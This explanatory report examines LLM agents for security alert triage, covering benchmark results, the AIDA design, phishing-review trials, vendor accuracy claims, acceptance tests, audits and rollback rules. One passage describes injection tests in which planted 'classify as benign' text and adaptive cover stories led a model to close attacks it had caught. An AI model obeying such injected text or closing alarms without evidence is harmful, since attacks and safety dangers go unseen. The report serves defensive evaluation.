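*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* measured the problem in security triage with a test called ALERT-BENCH. The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs that included a multi-stage attack and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alarms, 225 of them from the attack. An agent received one alarm at a time, searched the surrounding logs as it chose, then closed or escalated the alarm.

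All five agents used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, but organized the work differently. The simplest ran up to three searches and then answered. Another chose each search based on the previous result, and a third did this three times and took a majority vote. The other two reviewed their own verdicts, one by criticizing them and the other by writing and answering questions to check them.

The simplest agent did best, but still missed 40.4% of the attack alarms. The agent with checking questions missed 70.2% and processed more than six times as much text. When every search returned nothing, the simplest agent closed 80% of attack alarms and each of the others closed at least 88%. The simplest agent closed only 28% when at least one search returned a record.

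The five agents closed 1,148 investigations after every search had come back empty. The alarm was harmless in 937 of these, or 82%. But 82% of all alarms in the test were harmless, so the empty searches barely helped to separate harmless alarms from attacks. Closing these alarms looked accurate only because most alarms were harmless.

Empty searches explain only part of the failure, because they preceded 211 of the 602 misses. In the other 391, the agent found records and closed the alarm anyway. The agents also chose their own searches, so some empty results may have come from alarms that were hard to investigate for other reasons.

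Self-review made the agents' verdicts less accurate. The self-critical agent corrected 16 verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alarms, and it missed six more attacks than before its review. The agent with checking questions corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong, and after review it missed 54 of the 121 attacks it had originally caught. The self-critical agent made most of its changes without new evidence, so it was mainly reinterpreting what it had already read.

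The agents often disagreed, and an owner can use that disagreement to catch more attacks. At least one of the five agents escalated 199 of the 225 attack alarms, or 88%, while the best single agent caught 60%. Escalating every alarm that any agent flagged would have sent analysts 342 alarms, 143 of them false. A majority vote discards this information because it closes an alarm even when one investigation in three found it suspicious.

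### Requiring more evidence to close than to escalate

A careful investigator would look harder before closing an alarm than before passing it on. The five agents made roughly the same number of searches before either decision, and four of them found fewer records before closing an alarm than before passing one on. The researchers therefore designed a system, AIDA, that sets a higher standard for closing alarms.

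In AIDA, one model plans the investigation, and ordinary software runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, came back empty or failed. The planner then writes a verdict that cites its evidence. Another model challenges the verdict without seeing the planner's private reasoning. A third model, the judge, either decides or names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to three.

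The judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alarm. Its instructions allow it to close one if evidence positively explains the activity as harmless, if the investigation is complete enough to justify closing, or if the alarm itself shows no sign of attacker tools, reconnaissance or abnormal behavior. A lack of supporting events elsewhere is not enough to close an alarm.

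On the same 1,247 alarms, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alarms (3.1%). It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alarm and 2.3 before escalating one. It sent more alarms to analysts than the five agents did, escalating 18.4% of the total compared with their 8.5% to 14.0%, but only 12 of its 230 escalations were false. Attacks made up 18.0% of the alarms, so any system that caught them all would have had to escalate at least that many.

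AIDA missed seven alarms, and four of them came from the attack's two rarest stages, which produced only five alarms in total. Five alarms are too few to estimate a rate, but the overall recall of 96.9% comes almost entirely from two common types of scanning, so it is less reassuring for rare safety signals. Three of the seven missed alarms had log entries that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number. Judging such an alarm requires information from outside it, such as a record of approved maintenance.

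The researchers compared AIDA with the five agents on only one attack scenario. They also ran it on a second, with 337 alarms, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alarms. For the one it missed, the planner searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attack and found only the original alarm. All three models then agreed to close it, which is the error the design was supposed to prevent. Both scenarios come from the same family of test data, and no trial of AIDA in a working security center has been published.

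It is also unclear which part of the design prevented the misses. In a smaller test with 54 attack alarms, the planner alone caught 50, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The full system raised one false alarm, compared with the planner's five. In the main test, the judge correctly overturned 31 of the planner's verdicts, but all 31 were harmless alarms that the planner had wanted to escalate. The challenge and the judge therefore saved analysts' time but did not catch any attacks that the planner had missed.

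The improvement in recall probably came from the planner's instructions, the way the software recorded evidence, or both, but the researchers did not test the instructions separately. The instructions describe wrongly closing an alarm as the worse mistake and explain what would justify closing one, which is much more specific than the general warning that had no clear effect in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

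How well a written standard works also depends on the model that applies it. The small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1 under AIDA's rules, but Llama 3.1 8B caught only five of the 54 attack alarms. The rules also don't specify what to do when the investigation finds neither evidence of an attack nor a harmless explanation. The judge can ask for more evidence, but it must choose a verdict in the last round. With GPT-4.1, it never used a second round.

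### Limiting the model's authority with fixed rules

An owner can enforce some limits in ordinary software instead of relying on the model's judgment, as Canale did in the simulated company. The important measure is the lost case, a real incident that the detectors found but has no alarm left in the queue after triage. When Gemini 4 could close any alarm, 12 of 39 detected attacks became lost cases.

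In Canale's recommended pipeline, before the model reads anything, fixed rules determine what it may close. The always-escalate rules described earlier send severe signals and alarms above a risk limit straight to analysts. The model can close any other alarm only by answering "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. The pipeline lost none of the 25 attacks in the first three simulated worlds and four of the 23 in the three new ones.

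The combined results show four losses in 48, or about 8%. Even the first result, zero losses in 25, is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 11%. Canale therefore describes that result as a property of those three worlds, not of the pipeline.

The count of lost cases understates the model's mistakes. In the first three worlds, the model closed 109 alarms that contained evidence of an attack. Each of those attacks had another alarm that reached an analyst, so no case was lost. The pipeline raises alarms on the people, devices and services linked to an attack, so one incident usually produces several. A rare safety problem, such as the cryptocurrency mining at the Illinois center or a missing machine guard, may produce only one alarm or message. The same rules are therefore likely to give a staff inbox less protection.

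The confidence requirement did help. Without it and the risk limit, Gemini 4 would have lost four of the attacks in the first three worlds, and the two rules together added 2.5 false alarms a day. But a confidence threshold works only if the stated confidence tracks how likely the model is to be right. Canale's own small models reported 0.9 for every answer, so the threshold never stopped them. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model gives its verdict and calibrating it on alarms kept out of training, but did not test this.

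Applying the risk limit before calling the model doesn't change any decisions, but it avoids 19% of the calls and sends the riskiest alarms to analysts without waiting for the model's output.

### How well people catch the agent's mistakes

Human review is the usual safeguard against a model's errors. Microsoft sells an agent that sorts the emails employees report as possible phishing, which are attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested human review for Microsoft with 167 professional security analysts.

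Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group sorted emails that arrived in random order, without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had labeled malicious first. The remaining 59 received the emails in that order but didn't know that an agent had arranged them.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts would respond. Each analyst's queue of 25 included one malicious email labeled "not malicious" with a plausible false explanation, and one harmless email labeled "malicious". The planted errors gave the agent a recall of 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements.

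| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly labeled "not malicious": missed | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correctly labeled "not malicious": judged harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly labeled "malicious": judged malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, correctly labeled "malicious": judged malicious | 88% | 82% |

The verdict "not malicious" clearly influenced the analysts, whether it was right or wrong. The differences for emails labeled "malicious" could have been due to chance, and analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. Bono reasonably concludes that they weren't simply approving the agent's "malicious" verdicts.

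The trial's incentives may account for some of the misses. Analysts earned four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless email, so marking an email malicious earned more points on average only if the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%. Bono had also told those who saw the verdicts that "not malicious" was right about 95% of the time, and pay depended partly on speed. An analyst who believed the 95% had good reason to agree quickly unless the email itself looked suspicious. Many working centers create similar incentives, so the trial's incentives don't make the result unrealistic, but a reward for finding the agent's mistakes might have reduced the 46%.

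### Whether people should see what the agent closed

Contrary to the usual call for more oversight, Bono recommends that analysts review only the emails the agent calls malicious and let the agent close the rest, because analysts mostly agree with its "not malicious" verdicts. Microsoft's product works this way.

Bono calculated the effect by combining the analysts' results on the emails the agent flagged with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. Given the agent's perfect record on the original emails, analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of that gain comes from not having to read the emails the agent didn't flag. If the agent had 80% recall and precision, and a fifth of the queue were malicious, analysts would find 3.1 times as many per minute.

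Under this method, overall recall can never exceed the agent's, however careful the analysts are. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts who confirm 88% of those, overall recall is 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. Bono found no statistically significant difference after adjusting for experience and concludes that the faster method does not reduce protection. But groups of about 55 people are too small to rule out a substantial loss.

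The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how many malicious emails the agent closes. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has 80% recall and precision. It flags 120 emails and closes 880, of which 24 are malicious.

| Who reviews the 880 closed emails | Malicious emails caught (of 120) | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 84 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 97 | 120 |
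| Analysts who don't see it | 104 | 300 |

Analysts who see the verdicts find 13 more malicious emails, one for every 68 they read. The last row optimistically assumes that the control group's error rates would hold in a pile with fewer malicious emails. Reviewing the closed pile is inefficient, as Bono says, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed email does. Finding those 13 emails justifies the reading if a miss is as bad as 1,000 wasted reviews, but not under the trial's four-to-one scoring.

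An organization that can't review every email the agent closes still needs to review some of them, or it can't tell whether the agent's recall is still 80%. Reviewers should judge a random sample without seeing the agent's verdict, because analysts who saw it missed nearly three times as many of the planted attacks. The extra false alarms from reviewing without the verdict matter less in a small sample, where a second reviewer can check every email that the first calls malicious.

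### What happens to alarms nobody reviews

In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that having people review every alarm can lower detection. In their example, software flags 98.4% of attacks, and reviewers mistakenly dismiss 10% of the attacks among the alarms they read. The system stops 97.1% of attacks when reviewers read 12% of the alarms, but only 88.5% when they read all of them.

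The result assumes, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge, that the system successfully acts on every alarm nobody reads. In most triage, an unread alarm leads to no action. If the same model closes unread alarms instead, reading 12% of alarms stops about 11% of attacks, and reading all of them still stops 88.5%. The result is therefore a reason to think carefully about what happens to unread alarms by default, but it isn't evidence that people should review less.

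A simulation by Canale illustrates the trade-off in letting software both act on alarms and close them. When a simulated person reviewed every alarm, the company contained 32 attacks, after a median of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. When a model isolated whatever it confidently classified as malicious and closed whatever it classified as benign, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day. But the company contained only 17 attacks, and two of the model's 16 daily interventions affected harmless activity.

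### A decision table

The evidence supports giving a model wide authority to escalate alarms but narrow authority to close them. The table lists working rules based on this, along with two further options for alarms that an investigation has not yet settled.

| Decision | When it applies | Who may decide | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Specific evidence explains this activity as harmless, or the searches would almost certainly have revealed a real incident | A model for approved alarm types, within fixed limits; otherwise a person | Reviewers check a random sample without seeing the verdict |
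| Ask for more evidence | A particular missing fact could change the decision, and somebody can get it now | A model or a person | After a set number of attempts, the alarm escalates |
| Hold | The missing fact will arrive later, and waiting is unlikely to add much harm | A person | The alarm has a named owner and escalates at a deadline |
| Escalate | There is a concrete sign of harm, the evidence conflicts, the type is severe, or no other row applies | A model or a person | The recipient sees what the investigation could not establish |

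The last condition for escalation fills the gap in AIDA's rules by sending an alarm to a person when an investigation ends with neither a sign of harm nor a harmless explanation. A held alarm must also go to a person when its deadline passes, because closing it then would only delay the miss.

Failed searches and conflicting evidence need their own rules. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, requires an agent to report that a necessary tool has failed and that it can't produce a reliable result. The agent fails if it finds a workaround and presents the result as complete. When sources contradict each other, it should point out the conflict instead of silently choosing one. In triage, the software that runs the searches can enforce part of this by preventing a model from closing an alarm while a required search has failed.

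Suppose a temporary worker writes on Thursday that a press is running without its guard. A model searches the inbox and finds no other complaints. That doesn't justify closing the message, because most people who noticed the problem may never have written. The maintenance log doesn't justify closing it either. It records that somebody removed the guard on Tuesday and replaced it on Wednesday, which doesn't explain a missing guard on Thursday. To find out whether the guard is on now, the model asks the shift manager for a photograph. If no photograph arrives within the hour, or if the manager insists that the guard never came off, the model sends the message to the safety officer.

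A photograph of that press, taken after the message and showing the guard in place, would justify closing the report about Thursday's danger. Someone may still want to know why the press had been running without the guard. The photograph shows only that the guard is there now, so the model shouldn't use it to close that question.

These rules will send more alarms to people, and a team may not be able to read them all. The unread alarms should then stay open, and whoever sets the budget should be able to see how many there are and how old they are. If the software closes them to clear the queue, the shortage of reviewers will look like a fall in alarms in the records.

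## Testing whether rare alarms survive

Limiting who may close an alarm does little good unless somebody checks that true alarms still get through. The first evidence a buyer sees is usually a percentage in a vendor's announcement, which a system that missed every attack could often match.

### Reading an accuracy claim

Suppose a security center receives a million alarms and 100 of them (0.01%) are true. Yang and colleagues linked the same share of alarms to successful attacks in Illinois. The table compares closing every alarm with a useful system that escalates 90 of the true alarms and 1,000 false ones.

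| Measure | Closing everything | Useful system |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that are correct | 99.99% | 99.90% |
| False alarms closed | 100% | 99.90% |
| Closures that are correct | 99.99% | 99.999% |
| True alarms escalated (recall) | 0% | 90% |

The security company Rapid7 advertises 99.93% "benign alert accuracy" in *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy*, where it also calls the figure a "benign alert closure rate". In a press release, it says the software closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy. These phrases could describe any of the first three rows, and in this queue, closing every alert would beat 99.93% on all three. Rapid7 does not give the number of attacks missed, the share of alarms that were true or how it checked the closures, so a buyer can't tell from this figure whether the product works well. Rapid7 also links the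 rate to more than 8 trillion alerts a week. If 0.07% of those stayed open, people would have 5.6 billion a week to read, so the two figures probably count different things.

CrowdStrike, another security company, has advertised more than 98% agreement between its triage software and its own analysts. If the analysts close 98% of alarms, software that closes every alarm will agree with them 98% of the time. The agreement rate also includes any true alarms that both the software and the analysts dismiss.

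CrowdStrike's later announcement, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, reports that a new model recognizes 64.8% of false alarms at 98% precision, compared with 21.8% for a simpler model. Precision is the share of closures that are correct, so 98% means two wrong closures in 100. In the research behind the announcement, *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold to reach 98% precision on two weeks of alarms, then tested it on the following week. The new model's precision fell to 90.8%, or about nine wrong closures in 100, while the simpler model's was still 98.3%. The 64.8% figure comes from that later week, so it was measured at 90.8% precision rather than 98%.

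The published figures imply that about 61% of the 42,686 alarms in the test week were malicious. The new model would have wrongly closed roughly 1,100 of these, or 4%, and the simpler model roughly 60. If the new model kept the same error rates in a queue where only 1% of alarms were malicious, 99.93% of its closures would be correct, which matches Rapid7's figure by coincidence. With the same 4% miss rate, the share of closures that are correct can therefore be 90.8% or 99.93%, depending on the base rate.

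Khanna and colleagues report the drop and recommend monitoring and recalibration. CrowdStrike's announcement omits it, and neither publication gives a miss rate by attack type. A buyer should ask any vendor how many true alarms of each type were in the test, how many of those the system closed, and how the vendor knew which alarms were true.

### Naming the alarms that must survive

An acceptance test starts with a list of the alarm types that must reach a person. The people who would deal with the harm should write the list before they see any results, and should include dangers that have never occurred locally. For a staff inbox, the list might include missing machine guards, falsified inspections and threats of violence.

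The tester then stages several incidents of each type and traces each one from the event to somebody's screen. For a missing guard, the tester sends messages that differ in length, tone and sender, including a vague one from a temporary worker. The recipient's manager should know about the test so that nobody stops a production line over a staged message.

Security tests also need an attacker who adapts. Canale first planted fixed instructions, such as "classify as benign", in text that an attacker could control. These instructions made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 4, close one extra attack, but did not make Gemini 4 close any more. Canale then had a second model write plausible cover stories and try again after seeing each verdict. Within eight attempts, Flash-Lite closed 15 of the 27 attacks it had previously kept. Gemini 4 closed four of 24 on the first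 attempt and no more in the next three. A test that uses only a fixed list of suspicious phrases would miss most of this weakness.

### Keeping whole types out of training

Developers often split past alarms at random into training and test data, which puts examples of every type in both. Such a test can't show how the system handles new types. The tester should instead keep some types entirely out of the training data and out of the work on rules, exclusions, instructions and thresholds.

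Canale tuned detection rules on 16 attack types, then wrote ten more types. The rules found 85% of attacks of the first 16 types and 22% of attacks of the later types. For a stronger method, which combined signals from linked people, devices and services, the detection rate fell from 97% to 30%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the later types were harder to detect, rather than because they were new. Three of them left traces in only one log and needed a kind of monitoring that Canale had not yet built.

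Comparing two versions of a system on the same alarms, one trained on alarms of that type and one not, helps show whether the system misses them because the type is new or because they are hard to judge. Canale's small model closed 86% of 83 attack alarms when its training had excluded their types and 23% when it had included them. This comparison exaggerates the effect of novelty, because 67 of those alarms were in the second version's training data. A fair test would keep the test alarms out of both versions' training data and vary only whether it included other alarms of the same type.

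The complete pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks of familiar types and 14 of 81 attacks of other types. Gemini 4 triaged the resulting alarms and changed neither number. The missed attacks had never raised an alarm, so a test that began with the alarms would not have counted them. For each type, the tester therefore needs both the share of staged incidents that raise an alarm and the share of those incidents that triage then loses.

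A buyer who doesn't know what a vendor trained on can't keep alarm types out of the training data. The best substitute is to invent new types and not show them to the vendor before the test.

### Counting lost cases by type

Canale's measurements show why the test should count lost cases as well as closed alarms. In one simulated period, the detectors found 39 attacks, and 59 of the resulting alarms contained evidence of an attack that the model could see.

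| Triage | False alarms a day | Attack alarms closed (of 59) | Lost cases (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 | 17 |
| Flash-Lite, with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, with severe signals bypassing it | 2.0 | 22 | 9 |

Used alone, each model removed about 90% of the false alarms but left 31% to 44% of the detected attacks with no alarm in the queue. This would have looked like a success on a dashboard, because the share of escalated alarms that were true rose from 57% to 88%.

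Counting lost cases instead of closed attack alarms can reverse a ranking. Letting severe signals bypass Gemini 4 resulted in one more closed attack alarm but three fewer lost cases. The limits on Flash-Lite prevented almost half of its wrongful closures but only about a third of its lost cases. In Canale's later pipeline, Gemini 4 closed 109 attack alarms without losing a case, while a small model trained by reinforcement learning closed 118 and lost four cases.

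A count of lost cases can still be too low, because Canale treats an attack as kept if any of its alarms remains, even one that would not convince an analyst. After a staged incident, the tester should check whether the person who received the remaining alarm could tell from it what was wrong.

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services report far fewer misses in *SIR-Bench*. They replayed variations of 129 past incident patterns in test cloud accounts, which produced 475 true incidents and 319 false alarms. Their agent searched the accounts' logs before deciding, and missed 14 of the true incidents, or 2.9%.

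| Category | True incidents | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force (repeated login attempts) | 135 | 1 | 99.3% |
| Unauthorized access | 186 | 5 | 97.3% |
| Malicious file execution | 54 | 2 | 96.3% |
| Misconfiguration | 100 | 6 | 94.0% |

The overall figure of 97.1% does not show that the miss rate for misconfiguration is about eight times that for brute force. Miss rates for the smaller categories are also uncertain. Two misses in 54 cases are compatible with a true miss rate from under 1% to about 13%, and the real uncertainty is larger because many cases are variations of the same pattern.

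These results don't contradict Canale's, because the tasks were very different. Begimher's agent worked on kinds of incident that Amazon's responders already knew, and 60% of its cases were true alarms. It could also search for evidence, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results. When Canale let Gemini 4 do its own searches, lost cases fell only from 12 to nine, and false alarms rose to 9.3 a day. By the overall count, Begimher's agent also kept 85 of the 319 false alarms, though the category figures imply about 100.

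Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with experienced analysts, who typically detect 85% to 90% of true incidents. That range comes from working security centers, not from analysts judging the same cases as the agent, so the comparison doesn't establish that the agent is better than people.

### Comparing with a system that closes everything

The tester should calculate every reported measure for a hypothetical system that closes every alarm, and reject any measure on which that system scores well. Begimher's combined score passes this check because it multiplies recall by the share of false alarms closed, then scales the result. Closing every alarm therefore scores zero, as does escalating every alarm.

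The comparison is also useful inside a larger pipeline. In Canale's first three simulated worlds, a model that closed everything it was allowed to would still have left analysts 80% of the detected attacks. With the small model trained by reinforcement learning, the pipeline kept 123 of the 127 detected attacks (97%), but the model lost four of the 25 it decided (16%). A vendor should report both figures, because the 16% loss rate better predicts what will happen if the buyer loosens the fixed rules.

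A second useful comparison is to close the same number of alarms at random. If the system loses as many true alarms as random closing would, it has reduced the workload without learning which alarms matter.

### Repeating the test

A single training run can do well by chance, as the wide spread between Canale's reinforcement learning runs showed. The vendor should train the system several times with different random seeds and report both the average and the worst result for each severe type.

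A finished model can also judge the same alarm differently when it is run again. Gemini 4 kept one of Canale's simulated attacks in the main run but closed it when Canale scored the same attack again, even though the setting that controls randomness was at zero. Begimher and colleagues ran their agent ten times and found standard deviations of one to three percentage points, which is roughly five to 14 cases in 475 incidents. If a type of alarm must never disappear, a single loss in any run should count as a failure.

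The tester should fix all thresholds before the final test and run that test on alarms from a later period. CrowdStrike's drop from 98% to 90.8% appeared within a week of the data used to set the threshold.

### Auditing closures after launch

After launch, reviewers should open a random sample of closed alarms without seeing the system's verdict. Suppose triage closes 20,000 alarms in a month, and reviewers open 300 and find no true ones. If a share p of the closures were misses, the chance of this happening would be:

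(1 − p)^300

At p = 1%, the chance is just under 5%. The audit therefore rules out a share above about 1% with 95% confidence, but 1% of 20,000 is still 200 missed alarms. Dividing three by the sample size is a quick way to get the same answer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety, where a side effect that nobody saw in a trial may still exist.

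The 200 missed alarms are an upper limit, and triage may have missed none. But if it escalated 100 true alarms that month, its recall could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), on document searches, warns that small samples can wrongly suggest perfect recall. People who assess their own work therefore have an incentive to sample less. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), on legal document review, similarly says that samples of 385 or even 2,400 can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. Lowering the limit in this example from 200 missed alarms to 20 would take about 2,800 reviews.

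Dividing the sample by alarm type makes better use of the same 300 reviews. Suppose triage closed 19,600 login alarms, 380 alarms about stored passwords and 20 alarms of a new type. The table gives the largest number of misses there could be in each type if the reviews found none, at 95% confidence for each type separately.

| Type | Reviews in proportion to volume | Possible misses | Reviews favoring rare types | Possible misses |
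|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | 294 | about 200 | 180 | about 320 |
| Stored passwords | 6 | 148 | 100 | 9 |
| New type | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The second plan gives weaker evidence about logins but much stronger evidence about the alarm types most likely to hide a rare safety signal. To estimate the overall miss share from this sample, the auditor weights each type's result by the number of closed alarms of that type.

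*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used this method to check a literature search. A second reader examined 122 of the 591 rejected papers, including at least two from each of 41 categories and none that the same reader had rejected. An estimated 4.5% of the rejections were wrong (range 0.7% to 8.4%), which implies that about 21 of the 469 papers nobody reread were suitable. Two checks are too few to clear any one category, because even if half of its rejections were wrong, two checks would find no errors about a quarter of the time.

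These calculations assume that reviewers recognize every true alarm they see. At the error rates in Bono's phishing trial, the limit of 200 missed alarms would rise to about 370 if reviewers saw the system's verdict and to about 240 if they didn't. An explanation of each closure, such as the one Rapid7 (2025) offers customers, can help find the cause of a miss, but reviewers should read it only after recording their own verdict.

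### Signs that alarms have begun to disappear

A random sample may take months to reveal a problem with a rare type of alarm, so the owner should also count, for each type, how many alarms its source raises and how many reach a person.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A type vanishes from the queue while its source still fires | Somebody renamed the type or merged it with another | All recent closures of that type |
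| Closures jump after retraining, a model update or a new target | A noisy source appeared at the same time | The acceptance test, on both the old and new versions |
| Fewer types reach people, though sources haven't changed | Several problems really ended | Escalation rates for each missing type |
| The model gives nearly every closure the same confidence | The alarms are almost identical | Confidence on known true alarms |
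| A customer or an accident reveals an incident first | The detectors never raised an alarm | Closed alarms from the weeks before |

Comparing the queue with the source matters because rare alarm types often go quiet by chance. If people see an average of three alarms of a type each month, they have a 5% chance of seeing none in a given month. An owner who watches 40 such types should expect an average of two to go quiet each month, even if triage is working properly. If the source raised its usual three alarms and none reached a person, triage is the cause.

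A stable overall score can also hide changes in the mix of threats. Canale followed a malware classifier for 11 months after its training, and its ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones barely changed. Over those months, the share of each month's malware from families absent from its training grew from 1.3% to 18%. The classifier detected 70% to 96% of that malware and 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged up to 0.62% in a month.

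Staged incidents need to continue after launch. Canale recommends replaying simulated attacks every night, including types kept out of tuning. A staff inbox might need only one staged message a month for each severe type. The staged alarms should vary and stay out of the training data, or the system may learn to recognize the test.

### When to roll back

The owner should set the conditions for a rollback before launch, because once the queue is shorter, everyone will have a reason to delay one. For a severe alarm type, the system should be rolled back if it closes one staged incident or if reviewers find one true alarm among the closures. If a type stops reaching people while its source still fires, people should review all its alarms until somebody can explain the change. Automatic closure should also stop if the audit or the record of closures fails, since nobody could then detect a problem.

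For minor types, the owner can set an acceptable miss rate. If that rate is one miss in 1,000 closures, a sample of 300 will contain two or more misses only about 4% of the time, so two misses in one sample are a reasonable trigger.

If triage has failed for one type of alarm and the cause is clear, people can take back that type alone. If it has failed for several types, or nobody knows why it failed, the owner should restore the previous version, including its thresholds and exclusions. Someone whose performance review doesn't depend on the length of the queue should have the authority to order a rollback.

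Restoring an old version doesn't reopen the alarms that the new one closed. Reviewers need to reopen every alarm of the affected type closed since that type's last successful test, starting with those where the harm could still be continuing. Until they have done so, those closures should stay out of the training data.
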